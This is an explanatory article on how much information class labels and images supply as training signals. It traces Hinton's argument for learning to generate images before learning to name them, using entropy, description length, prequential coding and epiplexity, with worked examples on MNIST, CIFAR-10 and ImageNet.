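# How much a training signal can teach: class labels compared with learning to generate the data

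## What is a training signal, and how is its information measured?

Machine learning means fitting a computer program to examples instead of writing out its rules by hand. On each example, a scoring rule compares the program's output with a training signal, which may be the name of the object in a photograph, the photograph itself, a caption, or a reward for a good move in a game. A class label, which names one category from a fixed list, carries a few bits of information, while an image carries thousands. Because of this difference, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued from the 1990s on that a network should learn to generate images before it learns to name them.

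### Networks, losses and new examples

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. It is built from neurons, each of which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and another number called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2024) defines a deep network as a stack of layers of such neurons, where each layer takes its inputs from the one before. The network can be written as y = f_w(x), where x is the input, y is the output, and w is the list of parameters, meaning all the weights and biases. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, x is a list of pixel brightnesses and y is ten probabilities, one for each digit, which add up to 1.

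The parameters start at random values, so the first outputs are useless. A loss function measures the mismatch between the output and the training signal as a single number, which is lower when the match is better. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with a new gradient, usually computed on a small batch of examples. An algorithm called backpropagation computes all the entries in one sweep from the output layer back to the input. A cruder method is to change the weights at random and keep the changes that help. *To Recognize Shapes, First Learn to Generate Images* (Hinton, 2006) puts backpropagation's advantage over this method at a factor equal to the number of weights.

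The goal of training is generalisation, which means a low loss on new examples from the same source as the training examples. To estimate it, researchers keep back a test set that the network never trains on. A network can fit its training examples perfectly without generalising. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) points to image classifiers that reach 100% accuracy on training images with random labels, where there is nothing to generalise. Why networks that can memorise this much still generalise from real labels remains a central question of learning theory, according to *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026).

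Research on this subject often uses two image collections, MNIST and the ImageNet challenge set. MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, in ten classes. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels, or 784 numbers. The ImageNet challenge set has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. It became famous in 2012, when a deep network named AlexNet beat every competing method on it by a wide margin.

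### Naming a picture and generating one

Take a picture of a seven that is smaller than any in MNIST, five pixels by five, with each pixel either inked or blank:

```
XXXXX
....X
...X.
..X..
..X..
```

A discriminative model takes this picture and returns a probability for each digit, which might be 0.9 for a seven, 0.08 for a one, and the remaining 0.02 spread over the other eight. The notation is p(label | image), the probability of the label given the image. Training such a model on images with their correct labels is the standard case of supervised learning, and the training signal for this example is the single word "seven". The model does not represent how likely the picture itself was. Hinton described discriminative training as ignoring the structure in the input and capturing only how the output depends on the input.

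A generative model gives a probability to the picture itself, p(image). There are 2²⁵, or 33,554,432, possible pictures of this size, and the probabilities of all of them must add up to 1. Nearly all are speckle. A good generative model of digits gives the seven above far more than an even share and gives the speckle far less, and training works by raising the probability of the pictures in the training set. The signal is then the whole picture. One way to build such a model is to go through the pixels in reading order and predict each from those before it:

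p(image) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x₂₅ | x₁, …, x₂₄)

Each factor is a small classification task with the true pixel as its label, so one picture provides 25 such tasks. Sampling the pixels one after another from these probabilities produces a new picture, which is why the model is called "generative". A generative model can also cover images and labels together, and Bayes' rule then turns it into a classifier: p(label | image) = p(image | label) · p(label) / p(image).

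The pixel-by-pixel model needs no human labels. Supervised learning requires only a target to score the current guess against, and that target can come from a human annotator or from another source. Rothschild (2026) builds an account of modern AI on this point in *The New Associationism*. Training on targets made from the data themselves, for instance by hiding part of an image and predicting it from the rest, is usually called self-supervised learning.

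Such training often serves as pretraining, a first stage on plentiful data. Fine-tuning, a shorter second stage, then trains the model on the task the user wants done. In Hinton's 2006 experiments, pretraining built three layers of feature detectors from MNIST images alone, and fine-tuning then adjusted them slightly using the labels.

A linear probe tests what the network learned in the first stage. The experimenter freezes the network and trains only a linear classifier on its features, so a good score means that a linear classifier can separate the classes using those features. Hinton reports a comparison of this kind in his tutorial slides, *Deep Belief Nets*, using small images of toy animals, people, planes, trucks and cars. A linear classifier had an error rate of 30.2% on the raw pixels, 14.9% on a first layer of learned features and 10.2% on a second.

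### Bits, entropy and mutual information

The unit for comparing these signals comes from telephone engineering. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, measured the information in a choice by the logarithm of the number of equally likely possibilities. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, a word Shannon credited to J. W. Tukey. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. A choice among ten equally likely classes carries log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits; Shannon's example was the ten-position digit wheel of a desk calculator. The fraction is an average over many labels. Three yes-or-no questions can distinguish only eight classes and four can distinguish sixteen, but identifying a thousand labels in a row takes about 3,322 questions if each question may concern the whole sequence.

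When the possibilities are not equally likely, an outcome of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so rare outcomes carry more. In the English letter frequencies that MacKay (2003), in *Probability, Entropy, and Inference*, tabulates, a "z" carries 10.4 bits and an "e" only 3.5. Entropy is the average over all outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

The entropy of MacKay's 26 letters and the space is 4.1 bits, compared with 4.75 if all 27 were equally frequent. Entropy is highest when the outcomes are equally likely, so a ten-class label has an entropy of at most 3.32 bits. If half the images belong to one class and the other nine classes share the rest evenly, the entropy of the label falls to 2.58 bits, the same as a roll of a fair die. If 91% of the images are in one class and 1% are in each of the others, it is only 0.72 bits.

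A label also tells less to someone who can already guess it from the image. Conditional entropy measures the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for an observer who knows X:

H(Y | X) = −Σ p(x, y) log₂ p(y | x)

For a person looking at clearly written digits it is close to zero. The amount by which knowledge of X reduces the uncertainty about Y is the mutual information of the two:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

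Mutual information is never negative because, as Shannon showed, knowing one variable cannot on average increase the uncertainty about another. It is also symmetric, so it cannot exceed the entropy of either variable. A picture may have an entropy of thousands of bits, but it shares at most 3.32 bits with a ten-class label, because that is the label's maximum entropy.

### Why a loss is also a code length

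Entropy depends on the true probabilities, and a network has only estimates. If outcomes follow the distribution P and a model predicts them with the distribution Q, the average of log₂(1/Q) is the cross-entropy:

H(P, Q) = −Σ P(y) log₂ Q(y)

Cross-entropy equals the entropy of P when the model's distribution matches P exactly, and is larger otherwise. A classifier's usual loss is cross-entropy computed one example at a time as −log₂ q(label | image), where q(label | image) is the probability that the model gave to the correct class. Many programs use natural logarithms, and dividing their result by 0.693 converts it to bits.

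| Probability given to the correct class | Log-loss in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.64 |
| 0.1 (an even guess among ten) | 3.32 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 |

These numbers are message lengths. Suppose Alice has a set of images with their labels, Bob has the same images without labels, and both have a copy of the same model. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few binary digits as possible. Suppose also that there are four classes, and that for one image the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Alice can use the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 for these classes. No codeword is the beginning of another, so Bob always knows where each one ends. Their lengths of 1, 2, 3 and 3 digits are exactly −log₂ of the probabilities.

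By Kraft's inequality, the codeword lengths ℓ in any code of this kind satisfy Σ 2^(−ℓ) ≤ 1. A short codeword for one outcome therefore forces longer ones on others, just as a high probability for one outcome leaves less for the rest. Yang and colleagues note that, conversely, any distribution Q defines a code with lengths −log₂ Q(y), which is optimal to within one bit. If the model in the example is right, Alice's messages average 1.75 digits, which is the entropy. If the four classes are instead equally frequent, the same code averages 2.25 digits, which is the cross-entropy. A plain two-digit code would average 2, so using the wrong model adds 0.25 digits per message.

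Most probabilities are not powers of one half, and rounding every codeword up to a whole number of bits would waste bits. Arithmetic coding, described in *Ranking LLMs by compression* (2024), avoids this by coding the whole sequence at once. Alice starts with an interval of length 1. For each label, she keeps a fraction of the current interval equal to the probability the model gave that label. After three labels with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, the interval has length 0.405. Identifying an interval of that size takes −log₂ 0.405 = 1.30 bits, which is the sum of the three log-losses. Rounding happens only once for the entire sequence, and according to Blier and Ollivier it adds at most one bit for a whole dataset. Minimising a classifier's loss is therefore the same as finding the shortest code for the labels, given the images.

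The same reasoning applies to generative models, so labels and images can both be measured in bits. The loss −log₂ p(image) is the number of bits Alice needs to send the image itself. The small seven takes 25 bits under a model that treats every pixel as a coin toss, and fewer under one that has learned the patterns of pen strokes.

Bob does not start out with a trained model, so the description length of the data must also include the bits needed to describe the model. Sending the parameters directly is impractical. Blier and Ollivier calculate that a million parameters, at 32 bits each, take about 200 times as many bits as the uncompressed labels of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. A prequential code avoids sending the parameters. Alice and Bob begin with identical untrained networks, and Alice sends a first batch of labels at the full 3.32 bits each.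 Both train their networks on that batch in the same way, Alice uses the improved predictions to code the next batch, and they repeat the process until Bob has all the labels and a trained network. On MNIST, this reduced the average to about 0.07 bits per label. Random labels cannot be compressed this way, however well a network memorises them, so description length is a better sign of learning than accuracy on the training set.

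All these figures for labels are averages. The logarithm of the number of classes limits the average, but a single label can teach much more. Imagine 1,024 equally plausible rules for sorting images into "yes" and "no", and an image to which only one of the rules answers "yes". If the label is "yes", it eliminates the other 1,023 rules and removes 10 bits of uncertainty. Its code length is also 10 bits, because a learner who weighs all the rules equally gives "yes" a probability of 1/1,024. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) use a similar case in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* to argue against the common belief that a yes-or-no label can supply at most one bit. But the answer will be "no" 1,023 times out of 1,024, and a "no" carries about 0.0014 bits. The average for this image is therefore 0.011 bits, well under one bit.

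## What did Hinton argue, and how did the argument develop?

Hinton and his co-authors made this argument in papers, tutorials and talks over about twenty years. It started in the early 1990s as a remark about how many parameters a digit recogniser can have. Hinton later extended it to the brain, and by 2009 he had added a claim about what causes an image and what causes its label. Throughout, he gave two reasons for learning from images. The first is that unlabelled images are easy to get, which matters when labels are scarce. The second is that an image constrains a network more than its label does. If the second is right, a network should learn from its images even when all of them are labelled.

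### How much information can the weights hold?

Before Hinton compared the bits in a network with the bits in its training data, *Network Generality, Training Required, and Precision Required*, a 1987 conference paper, counted the bits in a network's weights to estimate how much training data it would need. If connection i has a weight of bᵢ bits, the network has B = Σ bᵢ bits and can compute at most 2ᴮ different functions, from which training has to select a good one. A network with 1,000 weights of 8 bits each has B = 8,000. If every setting of those weights gave a different function, selecting one setting would take about 2,400 ten-class labels, at 3.32 bits each.

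In 1993, Hinton and van Camp argued in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* that a supervised network generalises well if its weights contain much less information than the correct outputs of the training examples. Otherwise, the weights have room to store the answers one by one. In terms of Alice and Bob, Alice sends Bob the weights and then the corrections that turn the network's outputs into the right answers, and training should minimise the total information she sends.

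A weight need not cost the 32 bits that a computer uses to store it. Hinton and van Camp gave each weight a spread of possible values, Q, in place of one exact value. They compared Q with a spread P on which Alice and Bob had agreed in advance. The cost of the weight in bits is then

∫ Q(w) log₂ [Q(w) / P(w)] dw

If the training data leave a weight as uncertain as it was at the start, Q equals P and encoding the weight takes no bits. If both spreads are bell curves with the same centre and Q is half as wide as P, encoding the weight takes 0.46 bits. A network can therefore have far more weights than its training data have bits, provided that most weights stay very uncertain. Hinton returned to this point in talks twenty years later.

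### Seven thousand digits

The phrase "bits of constraint" comes from *Recognizing Handwritten Digits Using Mixtures of Linear Models*, a 1994 conference paper by Hinton, Revow and Dayan. They wrote that the labels on N training examples spread evenly over ten classes supply only N log₂ 10 bits of constraint, which severely limits the number of free parameters in a discriminative network. They had 7,000 training images, so their labels supplied about 23,000 bits. Their system had 384,000 parameters, more than sixteen for every bit in the labels.

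Hinton, Revow and Dayan fitted that many parameters by using the image itself as the target. They trained separate autoencoders for each digit. An autoencoder compresses its input into a short code and then tries to reconstruct the input from that code. One trained on twos reconstructs twos well and zeros poorly, so they recognised a new image by finding the autoencoder that reconstructed it best. The output has as many numbers as the image, so each example constrains the parameters in many more ways than a label does.

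The images came from United States mail and were scaled to 16 by 16 grey pixels. Each digit had ten autoencoders, because people write the same digit in different styles. Training first sorted each digit's images into ten rough groups. It then fitted one autoencoder to each group, moved each image to the group whose autoencoder reconstructed it best, and repeated these two steps until no image moved. Because the autoencoders were linear, each could be fitted with principal components analysis, a standard calculation that finds the few directions in which a group's images vary most. The whole procedure ran overnight on a workstation of the time.

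At 256 pixels each, the 7,000 images supplied about 1.8 million target numbers, or nearly five for every parameter. Neighbouring pixels are highly correlated, as the paper points out, so each image provided fewer than 256 independent measurements. Hinton and his colleagues also tried a more flexible version of the model, but it did no better, and they suspected that they had too little data to estimate its extra parameters. Some pixels near the edge were blank in every image belonging to a given autoencoder. The labels also contributed more than the bit count suggests, because the researchers used them to sort the training images by digit before any fitting began. In the notation of the previous section, the autoencoders were models of p(image | label).

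### Predictable bits and redundancy

Dayan and Hinton's *Varieties of Helmholtz Machine* (1996) replaced the count of target numbers with a more careful measure, description length. In a Helmholtz machine, downward connections generate data from hidden causes, and upward connections infer those causes from the data. Dayan and Hinton wanted to explain why training such a network first could help later supervised learning. They argued that a network is valuable only if describing its parameters takes fewer bits than the network saves in transmitting the data.

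For labels, the argument goes as follows. Without a network, sending N labels takes about N · H(Y) bits, where H(Y) is the entropy of a label. With a network, Alice sends the parameters, which take L bits, and then the labels at a reduced cost. However good the network is, that reduced cost cannot on average fall below N · H(Y | X), the uncertainty about the label that remains once the image is known. So the network pays for itself only if

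L / N < H(Y) − H(Y | X)

The right-hand side is the mutual information of image and label, which Dayan and Hinton call the number of predictable bits in the label. For clean labels in ten equally common classes, it is 3.32 bits. If the labeler picks a wrong class at random one time in ten, it drops to 2.54 bits, because nobody can predict the mistakes.

For a generative model Alice sends the images themselves. If an image takes R bits in raw form, the same reasoning gives

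L / N < R − H(X)

The redundancy of an image is its raw length minus its entropy. The five-by-five picture of a seven in the previous section takes 25 bits in raw form. If the best possible model could code pictures of digits this size in 12 bits on average, the average redundancy would be 13 bits per picture, four times what a label could supply. For a photograph, the ratio would be far larger.

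This version corrects the 1994 one in an important respect. A five-by-five picture made of coin tosses also has 25 bits, but all of them are useless for learning, because no setting of the parameters predicts the next picture better than any other. A generative model can learn only from the part of the picture that follows a pattern. The correlation between neighbouring pixels, which made the 1994 count look inflated, is part of that pattern. Both inequalities give upper limits on how much an example could teach on average, and a real network may learn much less.

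Dayan and Hinton concluded from this that, under reasonable assumptions, learning the images first and the labels afterwards can be better than supervised learning alone, even if all of the data have labels. This depends on the labels being related to the hidden causes that explain the images. In the worst case they are unrelated, and all the extra information is irrelevant. "Luckily, the world is not like this," they wrote. In their view, the right response to something we see or hear nearly always has a simpler relation to how the data came about than to the raw data. They offered this as an observation and did not measure it.

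### A hundred thousand synapses a second

Hinton was always interested in the brain as well, where labels seem much scarcer. In *What kind of a graphical model is the brain?* (2005), he asked whether people owe their perceptual abilities to a few million generations of evolution or to a few hundred million seconds of visual experience. He argued that evolution has an information bottleneck because an animal's fitness is a single number that doesn't indicate which of its many features helped. A learning algorithm that computes gradients gets a separate number for every synapse, the connection between two neurons that acts as a weight. Hinton estimated that these gradients contain millions of bits of information per second, and bet that evolution's main contribution was the learning algorithm.

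The number of entries in a gradient is a poor measure of the information in a training signal, though. A classifier's gradient also has one entry per parameter, but for a given network and image, a ten-class label can produce only ten different gradients, so the label adds at most 3.32 bits. If a brain receives millions of bits per second to learn from, nearly all of them must come from its senses.

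By 2007 Hinton was giving a talk called *The Next Generation of Neural Networks* in several places. The abstract that McGill University posted gives two reasons for the disappointing results of the 1980s, one of which is that there was never enough labelled data to learn millions of complicated features. The remedy it proposes is to learn to generate data like the training data instead of learning to predict the labels. Hinton's talks of this period also quantified the shortage. A human brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses and a human life lasts about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, so about 10⁵ synapses have to be set in every second of life. Hinton concluded that labels could not supply 10⁵ bits per second and that only the sensory input could.

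This sum counts one bit per synapse and assumes that learning, not the genes, sets the synapses. The second assumption is partly reasonable, because the human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, and six billion bits cannot list 10¹⁴ separate values. But the genome could encode rules that each set a great many synapses at once. Hinton allowed for something similar when he added that the conclusion holds unless the weights are highly redundant. In the argument's favour, 32 years is a generous allowance for learning, since children recognise most everyday objects by the age of three, after only 10⁸ seconds.

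The number of synapses is uncertain too. Hinton's 2005 paper gives 10¹³ for the perceptual system alone, while the abstract of another of his talks, *How to learn an object recognition system with millions of parameters*, gives about 10¹² for object recognition. The table shows that this uncertainty makes little difference to the conclusion. Its last column gives the number of ten-class labels per second that would supply one bit for every synapse.

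| What the synapses are for | Synapses | Seconds | Synapses per second | Labels needed per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 10¹⁴ | 10⁹ | 100,000 | 30,000 |
| Perception | 10¹³ | 3 × 10⁸ | 33,000 | 10,000 |
| Object recognition | 10¹² | 10⁹ | 1,000 | 300 |

Even if the synapse count were a hundred times too high, labels would supply enough information only if a person heard 300 names a second, which nobody does. The assumption that every synapse needs its own bit is more doubtful. By Hinton and van Camp's accounting, a weight whose value stays uncertain requires no bits, so a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses might generalise well on far fewer than 10¹⁴ bits.

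### The dog and the cow

The amount of information in the data does not by itself justify learning to generate it, because that information may not be what the task needs. Hinton discussed this at more length in a 2006 report whose title became the argument's slogan, *To Recognize Shapes, First Learn to Generate Images*. The report describes two serious problems with training a deep network by backpropagation from random weights. The first is computational. If the starting weights are small, the gradient shrinks at every layer as it passes backward, and if they are large, the network may get stuck in a poor solution. The second is that labels contain few bits, so a large network needs a great deal of labelled data.

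His remedy was a strategy he called procrastination, in which the network leaves classification until later. It first learns a layer of features that capture regularities in the images, then a layer that captures regularities in those features, and so on. *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, by Hinton, Osindero and Teh, described a fast method for learning layers this way in the same year.

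The report's example is a set of pictures of a dog. The pixels are related in complicated ways, but a few latent variables explain most of the pattern: the dog's position, size, shape and colour. Some of these, such as shape, are also very good predictors of the label. It then makes sense to find the latent variables from the images and use the labels only to name them and adjust them slightly. Hinton said explicitly that discriminative training is a bad idea *if* the input has a lot of structure of this kind and the label is more simply related to the latent variables than to the pixels.

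By July 2009, in the *Deep Belief Nets* tutorial at University College London, Hinton had turned this condition into a pair of diagrams. They show two ways in which a labelled image might come about, and "stuff" is his word for whatever is out there in the world:

```
A.  stuff → image → label      Is the number of inked pixels even?

B.  image ← stuff → label      What animal is this?
```

In diagram A, the label depends only on the image. It records whether the number of inked pixels is even. The small seven has nine, so its label is "no", but a speck of dirt that added one pixel would change it to "yes". Knowing that the image shows a seven doesn't help predict the label. Hinton said that if labels were like this, it would be sensible to learn to predict them directly from images.

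Hinton thought that real labels follow diagram B, and he explained why in a talk at Google in 2010. If someone looks at a cow in a field and says "cow", a listener does not know whether the cow is brown or black, upright or dead, near or far away. A photograph would show all of this. Hinton therefore called the path from the world to the image high-bandwidth and the path from the world to the word low-bandwidth. He argued that the right way to connect images with labels is to learn to run the high-bandwidth path backwards, from the image to the things that caused it, and then to learn what those things are called. People get the concept of a cow by looking at the world and learn the name later.

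Diagram B has a simple mathematical form. If the label depends only on the stuff, s, then

p(label | image) = Σₛ p(label | s) · p(s | image)

The factor p(s | image) is the hard part, and a network can learn about it from unlabeled images. The factor p(label | s) may need very few labels. Suppose a network has learned to sort a million farm photographs into twenty groups, each with a single kind of animal. Twenty labels, one per group, are then enough to name the animal in every photograph. On this account, the low information content of labels does little harm, because they are needed only to name groups the network has already found.

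The argument then depends on whether a network can recover the stuff from the image. As evidence that this is possible, Hinton pointed out that people who look at a scene nearly always see correctly what is there. This shows that the path from stuff to image can be reversed, but not that learning to generate images is the way to reverse it. The diagram also has a problem, because people who label photographs for a training set usually see only the photograph, not the cow itself.

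### Label poverty and its other solution

In the 2012 slides *Does the Brain do Inverse Graphics?*, Hinton, Krizhevsky and colleagues called the shortage the "label poverty problem". Accurate labels are hard to get in large numbers, and each one typically provides only a few bits to constrain the mapping from inputs to outputs. The two solutions they listed were to learn features from unlabelled data by building a generative model of the images, and to work very hard to get lots of labels.

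A few slides later, the same deck reports the success of Krizhevsky's network, AlexNet, on ImageNet's roughly one million labelled photographs. Hinton and his colleagues remarked that a million images is only about a week of visual experience, at four glances a second for twelve hours a day. The comparison with human learning is incomplete, because people don't hear the correct name for what they see at every glance. But the network needed far less than 10⁹ seconds of data, and people had done the hard work of labelling it.

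In 2014, Hinton's *How to do backpropagation in a brain* drew a different lesson from the same figures of 10¹⁴ synapses and 10⁹ seconds. He argued that synapses are much easier to get than training examples, so it makes sense to use a very large network and add strong random noise to the activity of its neurons. The noise prevents the network from fitting accidents of the training set, much as averaging the predictions of many networks does. This is close to the 1993 idea that noise limits how much information a network can hold, although there the noise was in the weights. In a 2016 talk at Stanford, according to notes by the blogger dmm, Hinton argued for networks with many orders of magnitude more parameters than data points, combined with strong measures against overfitting.

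Hinton had earlier seen a surplus of parameters as a reason to distrust labels, but he now considered it a sensible design. In the 2014 slides, he still stated that most of the information in the final weights comes from modelling the inputs, and that the "precious information in the labels" is needed only for fine-tuning. But his case for pretraining had narrowed. In the abstract of a 2015 lecture at the University of Cambridge, he associated pretraining with having few labelled examples, credited it with starting the revival of deep networks, and described backpropagation as the method of choice for a wide variety of very difficult tasks.

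### The argument as numbered premises

Hinton's argument is spread across several texts. Together they give four premises and a conclusion, and different evidence would count against each.

1. **Labels carry few bits.** The limit on the average label is a matter of arithmetic, and no experiment will change it. Evidence could still show that the limit is unimportant in practice. People might produce so many labels that the total is large, or replace class names with something richer, such as captions.

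2. **Inputs carry many bits.** After Dayan and Hinton's correction, this has to mean many bits of redundancy. It would be in trouble if most of the detail in photographs turned out to be unpredictable noise. It would also be in trouble if the redundancy were mostly of a simple kind. If a small model that guesses each pixel from its neighbours captured nearly all of it, images would have little more to teach a large network.

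3. **A large network needs many bits to generalise.** The clearest evidence against this would be a network with far more parameters than its labels have bits, trained from random weights on those labels alone, that makes few errors on new images. A defender could answer that the weights of such a network contain little information despite their number. That may be true, but it gives up the step from a large number of weights to a shortage of labels, and the brain arithmetic depends on that step.

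4. **The causes that explain the input also explain the label.** This is the condition that Dayan and Hinton stated in 1996 and that the cow illustrates. A series of generative models that assigned higher and higher probability to real images, without producing features that were any better for naming them, would count against it. So would a finding that most of the bits in a picture of a cow describe things like the grass.

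5. **Therefore a network should learn to generate first and to name afterwards.** The four premises are not quite enough for this. They support learning from the images, but generating the images is only one way to do that, and learning to generate and to name at the same time is another possible order. Hinton's own 2005 model generated images and labels together. The conclusion would fail if some other way of learning from unlabelled images gave better features. Its strong form would fail if training on labels alone did just as well when every image had a label. The 2006 MNIST experiments tested that strong form, since all of the images used for pretraining had labels, and there pretraining did reduce the errors.

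## How many bits do labels and images supply, and must they match the number of parameters?

In his third premise, Hinton compares the size of a network with the number of bits in its training signal. Both numbers are easy to work out for the standard image collections.

### Label bits and parameters

MNIST's 60,000 labels supply at most 60,000 × log₂ 10 bits, or about 199,000. The network that Hinton, Osindero and Teh trained on those digits in 2006 had about 1.7 million weights, more than eight weights for every bit. An ImageNet label picks one of 1,000 classes, which takes 9.97 bits. The 1.2 million labels therefore supply about 12 million bits, and AlexNet had 60 million parameters, or five for every bit. These totals assume that each label names a single class. Soft labels, which give a probability for every class, can carry more.

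In 2012, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton counted the bits in AlexNet's labels, as Hinton had done for digit labels in 1994. They wrote in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that each example imposed "10 bits of constraint" on how the network maps images to labels. They found this insufficient for so many parameters. Without countermeasures, the network overfitted, meaning it did much better on its training images than on new ones.

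They used two main countermeasures. The first was data augmentation. They cut patches of 224 by 224 pixels from random places in each 256-by-256 photograph and added mirror images, which multiplied the training set by 2,048. They also varied the colour and brightness. The second was dropout, a form of the noise that Hinton later recommended for very large networks. At each training step they switched off each neuron in two of the layers with probability one half, so that no neuron could depend on particular others.

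Neither measure added any label bits. All 2,048 versions of a photograph have the same label, so once Alice has sent Bob one of them, she has nothing left to send for the rest. Augmentation instead gave the network the researchers' own knowledge that a cow moved ten pixels to the left is still a cow. The network's design also contained knowledge of this kind, because AlexNet is a convolutional network, which applies the same small feature detectors at every position in the image. Krizhevsky and colleagues argued that object recognition is too complex for even a dataset as large as ImageNet to specify, so the model needs a lot of prior knowledge to make up for the missing data.

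With this help, AlexNet learned from random starting weights and labels alone. The correct class, out of 1,000, was among its five best guesses for 83% of the test images in the 2010 competition. Having five parameters per bit caused real trouble but did not stop the network from generalising.

### Raw size, entropy and redundancy

The "information" in an image can mean four things: its raw file size, its entropy, its redundancy, or the amount a network learns from it. CIFAR-10 is a convenient example because researchers have published figures for both its images and its labels. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. At 8 bits per number, the raw size is 24,576 bits.

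Nobody knows the true entropy of such an image, but a model's average code length on new images is an upper limit on it. Researchers usually divide this length by the number of values in the image and report the result as "bits per dimension". *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (Shen, Gan and Ling, 2025) reports 2.50 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 using a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise from images. The entropy is therefore at most 7,680 bits per image.

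The redundancy is then at least 24,576 − 7,680 = 16,896 bits, about 5,000 times the 3.32 bits of the label. Dayan and Hinton treat redundancy as the upper limit on how much can be learned from an image. For MNIST, *Variational Polya Tree* (2025) reports 0.94 bits per dimension, or 737 bits for an image whose raw size is 6,272 bits. The redundancy of the 60,000 training images totals about 332 million bits, or nearly 200 bits for each weight in the 2006 network. The labels supply about an eighth of a bit per weight.

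Redundancy is a large overestimate of how much there is to learn, though, because it counts the saving from the same fact again for every image. For example, the corners of an MNIST image are nearly always blank. A model that knows this about one corner pixel saves almost 8 bits on every image, or close to 480,000 bits over the training set. But the network has to learn this fact only once, and a short message is enough to state it.

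Redundancy also depends on image resolution. Shen and colleagues report 3.01 bits per dimension for ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and 2.59 for the same collection at 128 by 128. The redundancy of one photograph therefore rises from about 15,000 bits to about 266,000, while its subject stays the same and its label still carries 10 bits.

### How to measure what a network absorbs

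The prequential code from the first section, which leaves Bob with both the labels and a trained network, provides a way to measure absorption. If Bob had had the trained network at the start, Alice would have needed fewer bits to send him the labels. Blier and Ollivier interpret the difference between these two message lengths as the information that the trained parameters contain about the data:

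absorbed bits ≈ Σᵢ (loss on example i before training on it − loss of the final network on example i)

On a graph of the loss during training, this is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at the final loss. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses the same area and approximates it by retraining the network after each block of examples, because retraining after every example would take too long.

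Suppose that a network learns from 16,000 labels in ten classes and finishes with an average loss of 0.30 bits.

| Labels | Average loss when Alice sends them | Excess over the final loss | Bits absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 | 3.32 | 3.02 | 3,020 |
| Next 1,000 | 1.30 | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| Next 2,000 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1,000 |
| Next 4,000 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 800 |
| Last 8,000 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 400 |
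| All 16,000 | | | 6,220 |

Alice's whole message takes 11,020 bits. With the final network, the labels alone would take 16,000 × 0.30 = 4,800 bits, and the remaining 6,220 bits are the area. The labels could have supplied about 53,000 bits, so the network absorbed roughly an eighth of that amount. Almost half of the 6,220 bits came from the first 1,000 labels.

The area is large only when the loss falls steadily for a long time. It would be zero if the labels were random, because the loss on new labels would stay at 3.32, and small if the labels followed an obvious rule, because the loss would drop almost at once.

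A small area can also be a good sign. A network that starts with useful features needs to learn less from the labels, so its loss falls sooner and its area is smaller. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, mention earlier work that used nearly the same area to judge pretrained features, with a smaller area counting as better.

In Blier and Ollivier's experiments, the whole prequential message for the MNIST labels took 4,100 bits, using an eight-layer network that reached 99.5% accuracy on the test set. For CIFAR-10, the message took 45,300 bits, with 93.3% accuracy. The information the network absorbed is only part of the message, so it must be less than 4,100 of the 199,000 bits in the MNIST labels, and less than 45,300 of the 166,000 bits in the CIFAR-10 labels.

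Better coding would lower these limits. A large network that has seen only a few examples can predict worse than an even guess, and the extra bits remain in the total. On CIFAR-10, the best network had to see 5,000 labels before its running total beat the plain code of 3.32 bits per label. Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, trained a network continuously, revisiting earlier examples, instead of retraining it block by block. They report much shorter description lengths than earlier results for several image datasets.

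### Epiplexity: structure that a limited learner can find

Finzi and colleagues turned the idea of absorbed information into a formal quantity called epiplexity, from "epistemic complexity". Take all the programs that can assign a probability to a dataset X within a time limit T. For each program P, add its own length in bits, |P|, to the average number of bits it needs to code the data. P* is the program with the smallest total:

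P* minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The epiplexity of the data is the length of P*. The second term, evaluated for P*, is the time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that still looks random to a learner with that much computing power. In the MNIST example, the fact that a particular pixel is nearly always blank is part of the epiplexity, while the wobbles of one person's handwriting belong mostly to the entropy.

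The time limit matters because data can have a simple origin and still be hard to predict. Finzi and colleagues demonstrated this with cellular automata. Each of these is a row of cells that are either on or off, and a fixed rule sets the next state of each cell from its present state and those of its two neighbours. Such a rule takes only eight bits to write down. They trained networks to predict a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead, using three different rules:

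- **Rule 15** produces repeating patterns. The loss fell quickly to its minimum, so there was little to absorb.
- **Rule 30** produces rows that look random. The networks made no progress, so they absorbed almost nothing.
- **Rule 54** produces a mixture of order and disorder. The loss kept falling slowly as training went on, and the epiplexity was high.

The rows have the same raw size in all three cases, and the rules are equally short. A learner with unlimited time could apply any of the rules 48 times. The networks could not do this, so with rule 54 they had to learn more regularities in how patterns move and collide.

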